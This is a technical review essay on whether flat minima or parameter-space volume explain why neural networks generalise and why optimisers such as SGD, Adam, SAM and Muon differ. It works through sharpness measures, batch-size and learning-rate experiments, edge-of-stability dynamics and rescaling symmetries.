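# Flat minima and parameter-space volume as explanations of why optimisers generalise differently

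## The question and the terms it needs

Generalisation is a model's ability to give right answers on data it was not trained on. Modern neural networks generalise well even though they often have far more adjustable numbers than training examples, enough to memorise the examples. One explanation is that training leads to flat regions, where small changes to the network barely raise its error, and that networks in flat regions do better on new data. Another is that, among the networks that fit the training data, good ones take up so much more room than bad ones that almost any training method will end at a good one. The two explanations overlap, and some authors derive one from the other, but the explanations differ on how much the training method matters.

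### Training, and the puzzle

A neural network computes a function from inputs, such as the pixels of an image, to outputs, such as the label "ship". Its weights, a list of numbers w = (w₁, …, w_N), determine which function it computes. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss L(w), which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on the training set. The loss landscape is this training loss viewed as a function of all the weights.

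Optimisers such as gradient descent lower the loss in small steps. At each step, gradient descent computes the gradient ∇L(w), the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way, replacing w with w − η∇L(w), where η is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a few randomly chosen examples at each step, and the number of examples is the batch size. Small batches make each step quicker to compute but noisier. Adam, a popular variant, also adapts the step size for each weight separately.

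The training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) defines the true risk, which is what matters in use, as the probability of misclassifying a fresh example from the same source. Researchers cannot compute the true risk directly, so they estimate it by the test error, the error on examples kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the difference between the error on training data and the error on new data. An interpolating network has zero training error, so its gap equals its error on new data.

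Classical theory bounds the gap by limiting the range of functions the model can express. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that this does not help here, because a network that generalises well can also fit random labels. They trained an image classifier with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. It reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 85.75% on the test set, without any of the usual measures against overfitting. When they replaced the training labels with random ones, the same architecture again reached 100% on the training set but 9.78% on the test set, which is chance. The network could therefore have merely memorised the real images, but it evidently learned something that applied to new ones. Adding random cropping of the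 images and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) raised test accuracy on the real labels to 89.05%, a useful gain but much smaller than the difference between 85.75% and chance.

Even with real labels, there are solutions within reach that fit the training data but generalise badly, and ordinary training misses them. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) found such solutions by adding a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on extra images. They trained two networks on a dataset of photographed house numbers, one normally and one with the added term, from the same initial weights and with otherwise identical settings. Both classified every training image correctly, but the normal network scored 97.1% on the test set and the other scored 28.2%. On a toy problem, they found bad solutions close to every point they checked along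 the path of SGD.

### Sharpness

Flatness concerns the shape of the loss landscape around a solution. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ. Near a minimum the gradient vanishes, and a small change ε to the weights gives

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + ½ εᵀHε.

The eigenvalues of H, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. A move of length ρ in the i-th direction raises the loss by about ½λᵢρ². Sharpness usually means the largest curvature, λ₁, or else the worst rise within a small region,

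max L(w + ε) − L(w), over all ε of length at most ρ,

which for small ρ is about ½λ₁ρ². Flatness is the opposite of sharpness.

*Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021) describes two recurring complications. First, trained networks often stop at points that are not true minima, so some of the eigenvalues are negative. Second, in networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive signals through and block negative ones, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's by α can change the curvatures arbitrarily while leaving the function unchanged. Adaptive sharpness, which scales the perturbations to the size of the weights, is a partial fix.

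### Why flat solutions might generalise

The oldest argument is about description length. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) describes a sender who has a set of inputs with their correct outputs, and a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender transmits a network's weights, then corrections for its errors. If the weights and corrections together are much shorter than the outputs, the network must have learned a real regularity.

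Precise weights take more bits to send, so using less precise weights can shorten the message. In Hinton and van Camp's scheme, the sender has a spread-out distribution Q over each weight and uses random bits to pick a precise value from it. Once the receiver can reconstruct the correct outputs, it can rerun the learning algorithm, recover Q, and work out which random bits the sender used. Because the receiver has recovered these bits as well, their number is subtracted from the length of the message. The remaining length for each weight is the KL divergence of Q from a prior P agreed in advance, ∫ Q(w) log[Q(w)/P(w)] dw, which is small when Q is about as broad as P. Less precise weights make the network err more, which lengthens the corrections the sender must include, unless the loss is flat around those weights.

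Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, turned this into a definition and a training method. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays small and the network's function almost unchanged. Inside the region they put a box centred on the solution, with half-width Δwᵢ for weight i. A weight can be encoded by repeatedly halving the interval of allowed values, using one bit each time to record which half contains the weight, until the interval fits inside the box. If weights lie between −1 and 1, a tolerance of ¼ either way takes at most three bits, and a tolerance of 1/1024 at most eleven. Doubling a tolerance saves one bit. The total number of bits for all the weights is −Σ log₂ Δwᵢ plus a constant, which is minus the logarithm of the box's volume up to a constant, so volume was part of the flatness argument from early on.

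The inference from "short description" to "low error on new data" is weaker than it looks. Description length depends on the code, so the same network can have a short description in one code and a long one in another. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual model, as opposed to a class of models, with generalisation. PAC-Bayes bounds do give guarantees, but only relative to a prior chosen before the data arrive, and choosing the prior amounts to choosing the code.

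A more visual argument treats the loss on new data as a slightly distorted copy of the training loss. A small shift in the landscape raises the loss only a little at the bottom of a wide valley, but a lot at the bottom of a narrow one. This intuition is reasonable, but it assumes that the distortion is about the same size in every direction and around every solution.

### Three things called volume

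The volume explanation starts from functions rather than from slopes. Each setting of the weights gives one function, and a great many settings give the same one. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, call this correspondence the parameter-function map. If p(w) is the distribution from which the initial weights come, the probability that random weights compute f is

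P(f) = ∫ 1[w computes f] p(w) dw,

where 1[·] equals one if the statement holds and zero otherwise. To make this measurable they identify a function with its labels on a finite set of inputs. With two classes and 100 test images, every network that fits the training set becomes a string of 100 zeros and ones.

Guess and check draws random weights repeatedly until the network fits the training set S. It returns a given function f that fits S with probability P(f)/P(S), where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. It doesn't use gradients or follow a path through the loss landscape, so any good generalisation it achieves comes from the architecture and the distribution from which the weights are drawn.

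P(f) is the function volume, but other papers use "volume" for different quantities. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure local volume. They start at one trained network, move outwards in straight lines until the loss or the change in behaviour passes a threshold, and take the size, or prior probability, of the region covered. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, estimate the density of solutions, which is how much of weight space has a given training and test accuracy, regardless of which functions the weights compute. They note that this differs from the local definition.

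These quantities can disagree badly. In the invented example below, the weights that fit the training set have a total volume of 100 units.

| Function | Test accuracy | Regions per function | Size of each region | Function volume | Total volume at that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 70% | 400 | 0.1 | 40 | 40 |
| C₁ to C₅₀ (fifty functions) | 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 each | 50 |

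A, the best function, has the largest local volume, and B has the largest function volume. Each of the fifty C functions is rare, but together they are common enough that the density of solutions peaks at 60% accuracy, and guess and check would return a 60% network half the time. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) raises the same possibility for real networks: many small minima with similar test performance can together take up more volume than one large minimum. A trained network with a small local volume therefore does not by itself refute the volume explanation.

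In high dimensions, small differences in width produce enormous differences in volume. In 1,000 dimensions, a region 10% wider in every direction has 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰ times the volume, about 2.5 × 10⁴¹. The corresponding curvatures are only 17% lower, which would be easy to overlook on a plot of the loss. This is the main reason for thinking that volume could outweigh everything else an optimiser does, since the chance of finding a region at random depends on its volume.

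It also shows that a sharper region can have a larger volume. Where the quadratic approximation holds, a region's width in each direction is proportional to 1/√λᵢ, and its volume is proportional to the product of these widths. Suppose the wider region just described is made 100 times narrower than the original in one direction. Its largest curvature is now 10,000 times the original's, so it is far sharper by the usual measure, but it still has about 2 × 10³⁹ times the volume because λ₁ describes only one of the N directions. Sharpness can also vary among the weights that compute one function, while P(f) is the same for all of them. Zhang, Reid and colleagues therefore treat flatness as an imperfect local measure of function volume.

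### What changing the optimiser should do

The flat minima hypothesis is that flatter solutions generalise better. Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, state it as a prediction that sharpness should correlate with the generalisation gap. The hypothesis does not cover which solutions training reaches, so explaining why trained networks generalise also requires the premise that optimisers tend to reach flat ones.

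The volume hypothesis is that networks generalise because well-generalising solutions fill most of the low-loss part of parameter space. Like the flatness argument, it needs a premise about training, in this case that the optimiser samples the low-loss region roughly in proportion to volume. Fan and colleagues use the name for the combined claim that gradient descent favours large-volume minima and that these are the flat ones. In this version, volume explains why training finds flat minima, which the flatness argument leaves unexplained. Pakman and colleagues object that the explanation should not stop at volume, because whether a solution generalises well depends on the test data as well as the network. They regard simplicity bias, the tendency of an architecture to produce functions with short descriptions, as more basic.

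If sharpness explains why optimisers generalise differently, then with the architecture and data fixed, the optimiser that reaches flatter solutions should have the smaller generalisation gap, and two optimisers that reach equally flat solutions should perform about equally well on test data. Čović and colleagues find that sharpness correlates with test performance among runs of one optimiser, but only weakly across optimisers.

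If volume is what matters, changing the optimiser should make little difference. Chiang, Ni and colleagues argue this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, and report that good generalisation does not depend strongly on the optimiser and appears even with methods that use no gradients. Earlier, Huang and colleagues had trained one image network with 13 methods. Every method generalised far better than a linear model that had a similar number of parameters to their main network and scored 49% on the CIFAR-10 test set. That comparison is good evidence that architecture matters, but weaker evidence that the optimiser does not, because a bias common to all 13 methods would give the same result.

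The volume hypothesis also comes in different strengths. In the strongest version, training draws networks exactly as guess and check would, except with a softer penalty on loss. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false of real networks. They defend a weaker version, in which volume governs which low-loss region training reaches but not where it ends up within that region. They also suggest why optimisers might generalise differently. To the extent that Adam approximates steps taken directly in the space of functions, it partly undoes the advantage that simple functions have in weight space, so it should generalise somewhat worse. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which seeks flat regions, should generalise better. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test by swapping optimisers, since a modest difference between Adam and SGD is now consistent with it too. A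 more direct test is to compare trained networks with random ones that fit the same data. If the trained networks generalise clearly better, the difference is optimiser bias, a preference among equally good fits that comes from the training algorithm.

### Two questions

Mingard and colleagues separate two questions that discussions of generalisation often treat as one. The first is why overparameterised networks generalise at all, even though the functions that fit the training set but fail on unseen data vastly outnumber those that succeed. The second is why a particular architecture, optimiser, batch size or learning rate does better than others among networks that already generalise reasonably well.

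For the house-number networks, a good and a bad fit to the same data differed by nearly 70 percentage points, whereas the well-known advantage of small batches over large ones, which did much to revive interest in flat minima, is at most about five. Mingard and colleagues think that function volume determines the broad outcome of training and that the optimiser's settings make second-order corrections. If so, volume could explain why networks generalise at all, while flatness, or something else about the optimiser, explains the last few points of accuracy. A correlation between sharpness and test error across batch sizes is evidence mainly about those last few points. An experiment with random weights is evidence about why networks generalise at all, and can also show what the optimiser adds if the experiment is precise enough to detect a difference of a few points.

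## Batch size and learning rate: do flatter solutions generalise better?

Large batches let many processors share the work of a single training step, but practitioners had long noticed that networks trained with them did worse on new data. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, compared large and small batches on six networks and argued that large batches did worse because they led to sharper minima.

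### The large-batch penalty

They trained each network five times with batches of 256 examples and five times with batches containing 10% of the training set, which is 5,000 images for CIFAR-10. They used Adam in both cases and trained until the loss stopped improving. To measure sharpness, they let each weight wᵢ move by up to ε(|wᵢ| + 1), with ε = 0.001, searched this box for the highest loss, and computed

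100 × [max L(w + δ) − L(w)] / [1 + L(w)].

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
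| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

Both batch sizes gave training accuracy above 98% on every network. For the deep CIFAR-10 network, the worst small change to the weights raised the loss by about 0.09 after small-batch training and by more than 9 after large-batch training. For comparison, assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives a loss of 2.3. The loss rose steeply in only a small share of directions, perhaps 5%.

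The effect has the same direction in all six rows, but its size varies. Sharpness rose about 107-fold on the deep CIFAR-10 network, which lost 2 points of accuracy, and about 9-fold on the shallow CIFAR-100 network, which lost 3. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but it gives little reason to think that sharpness on this scale measures how badly a network will generalise.

Keskar and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in small-batch gradients, which can knock the weights out of a narrow basin but not out of a wide one. In one experiment they trained with small batches for 100 epochs (passes through the training set), saved the weights after each epoch, and continued from each saved point with large batches. Large-batch training still ended at sharp, less accurate solutions when it started from early weights, but it reached flatter and more accurate ones when it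 started from later weights. Large batches can therefore produce good solutions if the starting weights are already in a good region.

An appendix to the same paper contains evidence against the simple claim that flatter solutions generalise better. When Keskar and colleagues trained on randomly shifted, rotated and mirrored images, the deep CIFAR-10 network reached 90.3% accuracy with large batches and 89.8% with small ones. Its large-batch sharpness was still 469, while they describe the small-batch values as similar to the earlier ones. Large batches were almost 3 points more accurate on the deep CIFAR-100 network, but still 1 to 1.5 points less accurate on the two shallow networks. So a large difference in sharpness can persist after most of the difference in accuracy has disappeared.

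### Longer training and larger steps

If the number of epochs is fixed, making the batch 32 times as large cuts the number of steps by a factor of 32. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, suspected that large batches generalise worse because they take fewer steps. They compared batches of 4,096 with batches of 128 or 256, using SGD with momentum, which adds a decaying sum of past steps to each new one. A 44-layer residual network reached 92.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with small batches and 86.1% with large ones, a bigger gap than any in the table above.

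They then removed the penalty in stages. Raising the learning rate by the square root of the increase in batch size brought accuracy to 89.3%. The network used batch normalisation, which rescales internal signals by their average and spread over the batch, and computing these statistics over groups of 128 examples brought accuracy to 90.5%. They then trained for as many steps as the small-batch run, which meant 32 times as many epochs, and reached 93.1%. Across six networks, large-batch training with all three changes matched or beat small-batch training on five and was 0.1 points less accurate on the sixth.

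This seems to conflict with the results of Keskar and colleagues, who had trained until the loss stopped improving. But Hoffer and colleagues found that extra time at a high learning rate helped even while validation error (error on held-out data used to monitor training) was not changing. The benefit appeared only after they lowered the rate, so a run that stops when the curves flatten would miss it. Flatness still had a role in their explanation. They found that the distance from the initial weights grew only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and they supposed that wide minima lie further away. However, they did not measure sharpness, so their experiments show how to remove the penalty but not whether flatness is the reason it disappears.

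Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, multiplied the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. If the gradient barely changes over k small steps, one step with k times the data and k times the learning rate ends in about the same place. They tested this rule on ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, training for 90 epochs each time. With batches of 256 and a rate of 0.1, the validation error was 23.60%. With batches of 8,192, which are 32 times larger, it was 41.67% at the same rate, 26.22% when the rate was multiplied by the square root of 32, and 23.74% when the rate was multiplied by 32. The last result also required raising the rate gradually over the first five epochs. Without this warm-up, the validation error was 24.84% and the training error was about 2 points higher.

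A network that fits its training data less well will usually do worse on test data, whatever the shape of its minimum. Goyal and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty with large batches on ImageNet was optimisation rather than generalisation. When they scaled the learning rate linearly with batch size, error still rose for batches above 8,192. Hoffer and colleagues found linear scaling less effective than square-root scaling on CIFAR-10.

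### The ratio of learning rate to batch size

Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, explained why a change in batch size might offset a change in learning rate. Averaging over S examples divides the variance of the gradient estimate by S, so a step with learning rate η adds noise of variance proportional to η²/S. The step also moves the weights a distance proportional to η along the gradient. The noise variance per unit of progress is therefore proportional to η/S, and runs with the same ratio should follow roughly the same course.

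They also derived a relation between this ratio and curvature. Suppose that the loss near the end of training is a quadratic bowl with its minimum at zero, and that the noise is strongest in the most curved directions, with a covariance equal to the Hessian. SGD then settles into a cloud around the minimum with variance η/(2S) in every direction, and its average loss is

E[L] = ½ Σ λᵢ · η/(2S) = (η/4S) Σ λᵢ.

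At a given training loss, a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size must go with a smaller sum of curvatures. This derivation applies within a single minimum and does not show which minimum training will reach. To study that, they assumed that the noise is equally strong in all directions and that training runs long enough to reach equilibrium. The relative odds of ending in each of two equally deep minima then depend on the product of all the curvatures, which determines the volume of the basin, rather than on sharpness in the steepest direction alone.

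Their experiments mostly fit the prediction. They trained four-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000, and kept those that reached about 100% training accuracy. Higher ratios of learning rate to batch size went with lower maximum curvature and better validation accuracy. On CIFAR-10, they varied either the learning rate or the batch size in cycles. Cycling the batch size gave 90.2% test accuracy and a maximum curvature of 9.0, compared with 88.2% and 19.5 for constant settings, at nearly the same training loss. Cycling the learning rate gave almost the same accuracy.

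This is better evidence for flatness than the original large-batch comparison, because the networks fitted the training data about equally well. But it still changes the noise and the sharpness together. The ratio of learning rate to batch size also cannot fully explain generalisation. When Hoffer and colleagues closed the gap, they used a batch 32 times larger but a learning rate only 5.7 times higher, so the ratio was 5.7 times lower, and extra training steps compensated. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that the equivalence failed when they scaled both settings up too far, and failed sooner with less training data.

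### The stability limit

The learning rate also limits sharpness in a way that has nothing to do with noise. Take a single weight w and the loss ½c(w − w*)², which has curvature c and its minimum at w*. The gradient is c(w − w*), so one step of gradient descent gives

w_new − w* = (1 − ηc)(w − w*).

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηc, where η is the learning rate and c is the curvature. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires 0 < c < 2/η. The upper limit on curvature is therefore 20 at a learning rate of 0.1, and 200 at 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 18, the factor is −0.8, so the weight jumps from one side of the minimum to the other but gets closer with each step. With a curvature of 22, the factor is −1.2, and after ten steps the error is about six times its original size.

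With many weights, the error along each eigenvector of the Hessian evolves separately, so the largest curvature, λ₁, determines whether gradient descent is stable. It cannot settle in a quadratic bowl with λ₁ above 2/η, however low the loss at the bottom. Momentum changes this limit. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives it as (2 + 2β)/η for the standard form, where β is the share of the previous step that carries over, and as (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η) for Nesterov's variant. At the common value β = 0.9 and a learning rate of η = 0.1, the limits are 38 and about 13.6.

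### The edge of stability

The limit matters in practice because training tends to reach it. Cohen and colleagues found this using full-batch gradient descent, which has no sampling noise. The sharpness tended to keep rising while it was below 2/η. Once it crossed that limit, the weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction, as the quadratic model predicts, and the loss spiked. But training did not diverge. The sharpness hovered at or just above 2/η, while the loss fluctuated over short periods and fell over long ones. They call this regime the edge of stability.

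The effect is large for standard networks. When one was trained on CIFAR-10 with steps small enough to avoid the limit, its sharpness rose from about 6 to 2,228. Ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.16, for which the limit is 12.5, took 329 steps to train the network. Staying below the limit throughout would have taken at least 16,622. In another experiment, the learning rate was lowered after training had reached the edge, and the sharpness immediately began to climb to the new limit, which shows that the earlier learning rate had been restricting it.

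It is harder to explain why training doesn't diverge, since it would on a true quadratic. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function with the same behaviour and proves that, from a large region of starting points, gradient descent ends with sharpness just below 2/η.

SGD is less predictable. Sharpness does not always settle during training, but larger learning rates and smaller batches still lead to flatter regions. Stability is an alternative to the explanation that noise pushes the weights out of narrow basins, though both mechanisms may well operate.

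None of this shows that flatter solutions generalise better. Cohen and colleagues explicitly did not claim that they do, and did not know whether sharp solutions differ from flat ones in any important way. Their results also make it hard to show this by varying the learning rate. If full-batch training ends at a sharpness near 2/η, a plot of test accuracy against sharpness is almost a plot of test accuracy against 2/η. Any other effect of the learning rate on generalisation would then look like an effect of flatness.

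With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the second derivative of the loss shrinks as a network grows more confident in correct answers. This reduces the sharpness, even late in training when the predicted labels may hardly change. A network that has trained for longer can therefore look flatter simply because it is more confident.

### The flattest regions

Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Flatland*, asked how large a step gradient descent can take and still converge. Their algorithm tries a step and checks the resulting loss against a reference value that can lie above the current loss, which lets the loss rise temporarily. If the step passes, the algorithm doubles it until it fails, and otherwise halves it until it passes. The product of step size and sharpness was often above 2 from the start of training, so these runs skipped the long initial rise in sharpness that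 Cohen and colleagues had seen with fixed steps.

In many runs the sharpness fell to exactly 2/K, where K is the number of classes. This is the lowest value possible when the loss is the squared error averaged over the K outputs. Each output has a bias, a weight that is added to it, and the second derivative of the loss with respect to each bias is 2/K. These second derivatives are diagonal entries of the Hessian. The sharpness is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which cannot be smaller than any diagonal entry, so it is at least 2/K, or 0.2 for ten classes.

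Runs that reached this floor within about the first 100 steps stalled. Their networks classified no better than chance, and more than 95% of the units in at least one layer output almost exactly zero. The Hessian had both positive and negative eigenvalues, so the runs had stalled at saddles, not minima. When Galli and colleagues kept the step size η below K, which keeps the limit 2/η above 2/K, training passed through slightly sharper regions and reached lower training loss and often better test accuracy.

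The flattest networks in these experiments failed on new data because they had not learned the training data. This result doesn't refute the flat minima hypothesis, which concerns solutions that fit the training data well, but it shows that sharpness can't be used to rank networks with different training losses. Galli and colleagues used only 5,000 training images per dataset and say that larger experiments are needed to confirm the differences in test accuracy.

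### Sharpness and accuracy across learning rates

The same difficulty affects a more recent attempt to support the hypothesis. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, measured curvature relative to the Fisher information matrix G, which measures how strongly each change to the weights alters the network's predicted probabilities. They defined sharpness as the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of G⁻¹H. In theory, this value stays the same when the weights change but the function does not, although the diagonal approximation they used has this property only roughly. They trained with SGD at four learning rates and a batch size of 128.

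| Learning rate | MNIST sharpness | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10 sharpness | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 73,102 | 0.968 | 1,176,416 | 0.717 |
| 0.01 | 7,629 | 0.981 | 386,314 | 0.807 |
| 0.05 | 168 | 0.985 | 148,640 | 0.748 |
| 0.1 | 3,668 | 0.977 | 95,287 | 0.609 |

On MNIST, sharpness and accuracy mostly improve together as the learning rate rises, but at 0.1 both get worse. The result at 0.1 supports the flatness explanation, because sharpness there moves with accuracy and not with the learning rate. On CIFAR-10, sharpness tracks the learning rate much better than it tracks accuracy. It falls at every increase in the rate, while accuracy peaks at 0.01 and then drops from 0.807 to 0.609. In all six pairs of CIFAR-10 runs, the flatter run has the higher learning rate, but it has the higher accuracy in only two.

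Ahmed and colleagues attribute the fall to unstable training at high rates. If so, the network trained at a rate of 0.1 probably fitted its training data poorly, and its generalisation gap may have been small even though its test accuracy was low. A fair test would compare networks that fit the training data equally well.

Each entry in the table comes from one run, and runs can vary considerably. On MNIST at a learning rate of 0.01, the single run had a sharpness of 7,629, while the average over three runs with the same settings was 12,285. The batch-size comparison used three runs per setting. On MNIST, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised sharpness from 388 to 71,656 and lowered accuracy from 0.985 to 0.977. On CIFAR-10, sharpness also rose with batch size, but accuracy was highest at the middle size (0.773, 0.803 and 0.766 for batches of 32, 128 and 512).

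These runs give little support to the paper's claim that its measure tracks generalisation where ordinary sharpness fails. In the batch-size comparison, the new measure is always between about 430 and 500 times the plain trace of the Hessian, so both rank the networks identically. The two measures disagree about SGD and Adam on CIFAR-10. Adam's solution is flatter by the new measure (226,738 against 386,247) but sharper by the plain trace (1,158 against 826), and it is slightly less accurate (0.794 against 0.803), so the plain trace ranks the two correctly. The theoretical argument also has a problem, because the paper's PAC-Bayes bound has sharpness in the denominator. The guarantee therefore gets stronger as sharpness increases, which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

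### Surveys of many networks

A few runs cannot separate the effects of sharpness from those of the settings that produced it. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographed house numbers. They varied batch size, learning rate, optimiser, depth, width, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). They stopped each run at the same training loss to avoid comparing well-fitted networks with badly fitted ones. They then tested about 40 measures as predictors of the generalisation gap.

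Their basic score was Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of networks and is 1 if the measure always ranks the gaps correctly, −1 if it always ranks them wrongly, and about 0 if its ranking is unrelated to them. A measure can score well on this without capturing anything about generalisation. One that reflected only a network's depth, and ranked networks of equal depth at random, would score 0.362. So they also computed τ within small groups of networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged it over all seven settings. The depth measure scores 0.11 on this stricter version.

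Measures based on sharpness, including some derived from PAC-Bayes bounds, did best overall, while many based on the size of the weights correlated with generalisation in the wrong direction. This is the strongest evidence here that sharpness is informative about generalisation across ordinary training choices. But even the stricter score doesn't establish whether sharpness affects generalisation. If a higher learning rate lowers both sharpness and the generalisation gap, sharpness will rank networks correctly as the learning rate varies, whether or not it affects the gap. Jiang and colleagues recognised this and also tested whether a measure still helps to predict the gap once the settings are taken into account, though they call their method only a small step towards establishing causes.

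Good average performance can also hide consistent failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures derived from this survey in each environment (roughly, each controlled change in the training settings) instead of only on average. It reports that every measure had at least one environment in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. Some did well in 90% of environments on the house-number dataset, but none was reliable across both datasets. A basic cause of good generalisation should not reverse its effect when the experimenter changes a different setting, so either these measures capture flatness badly or flatness is only one of several influences.

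### What a causal test has to hold fixed

To show that flatness itself matters, an experiment has to change sharpness while keeping the architecture, data, learning rate, batch size and number of steps the same, and the generalisation gap has to change as a result. Changing the learning rate should also make little difference to the gap when sharpness stays the same. The comparisons above show neither result, because they change sharpness by changing the learning rate or batch size.

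The networks also need the same training loss, not just the same training accuracy, because greater confidence lowers the curvature of cross-entropy. Each setting needs several runs because the effects are often one or two percentage points. Goyal and colleagues could detect a difference of a tenth of a percentage point only because their five runs varied by only about that much.

Changing sharpness on its own is difficult. The obvious method is to add a sharpness penalty to the training loss, but Jiang and colleagues point out that a null result would be ambiguous, because the penalty might make the loss harder to minimise, or ordinary training might already control sharpness in the same way. Comparing runs that differ only in their random starting weights avoids this problem, but their sharpness may not vary enough to reveal an effect. Full-batch experiments could also compare the two forms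 of momentum. With β = 0.9 and the same learning rate, their stability limits differ by a factor of 2.8, so they should reach different levels of sharpness with otherwise similar settings. Switching to a different optimiser can separate sharpness from the learning rate further, but it also changes many other things about training and makes the choice of sharpness measure more important, since the usual measures are sensitive to rescaling.

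## SGD, Adam, SAM and Muon compared by sharpness

Comparing optimisers by sharpness is hard because two optimisers can find different weights that compute the same function. The resulting networks make identical predictions on new data but can differ in sharpness.

### One function, many curvatures

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that this difference has no upper limit. A network with two weights is enough to see why. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct output for an input of 1 is 1. With squared error, the loss is

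L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²,

which is zero wherever ab = 1. The second derivatives are

∂²L/∂a² = b², ∂²L/∂b² = a², ∂²L/∂a∂b = 2ab − 1.

On the curve ab = 1, the Hessian has determinant a²b² − 1 = 0 and trace a² + b², so its two curvatures are 0 and a² + b². Every point on the curve gives the same function, which multiplies the input by 1, but the larger curvature is 2 at (1, 1), 100.01 at (10, 0.1) and about a million at (1000, 0.001).

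Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network has the same effect. With one hidden layer, multiplying the first layer's weights by α and dividing the second's by α divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by α² and multiplies the second layer's by α². Dinh and colleagues proved that such rescaling can make the largest curvature arbitrarily large at any minimum with a non-zero Hessian.

Measuring flatness by volume, as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber did, has a different problem, which is that the volume can be infinite. In the two-weight example, the points with |ab − 1| below some small s form a band around the curve, and at a given a the band has width 2s/a. The band narrows as a grows, but its area is still infinite because the integral of 2s/a grows logarithmically. Dinh and colleagues proved that in a one-hidden-layer ReLU network every minimum with non-zero weights in both layers lies in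 a connected low-loss region of infinite volume. By that definition, all these minima are equally flat. Function volume P(f) avoids this problem because it counts each setting of the weights by the probability of drawing it, and these probabilities add up to one.

Dinh and colleagues suspected that the problem with raw curvature began with the description-length argument for flat minima. The KL divergence between a distribution over weights and a prior stays the same if both are expressed in new units, but curvature changes. The argument therefore supports measuring flatness relative to a prior, and it supports using raw curvature only if the prior treats all weights alike.

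### Whether training reaches rescaled solutions

One reply is that training does not end at points like (1000, 0.001). *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) argues that the counterexamples are artificial, and that sharpness and test error correlate strongly in the networks that training produces.

*Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to take the reply seriously. It proves that the gradient is always perpendicular to the directions in which a continuous symmetry moves the weights. In the example, rescaling moves the weights along (a, −b) and the gradient is (ab − 1)(b, a), so their dot product is (ab − 1)(ab − ab) = 0. In the paper's numerical check on a small attention model, the share of the gradient along the symmetry was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, compared with 0.35 for random matrices of the same shape.

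Gradient descent with very small steps therefore keeps a² − b² constant. A step of ordinary size multiplies this difference by 1 − η²(ab − 1)², which usually shrinks it. So training that starts with balanced layers will not drift to (10, 0.1). Because of the 2/η limit, training could settle there only with a learning rate below 0.02.

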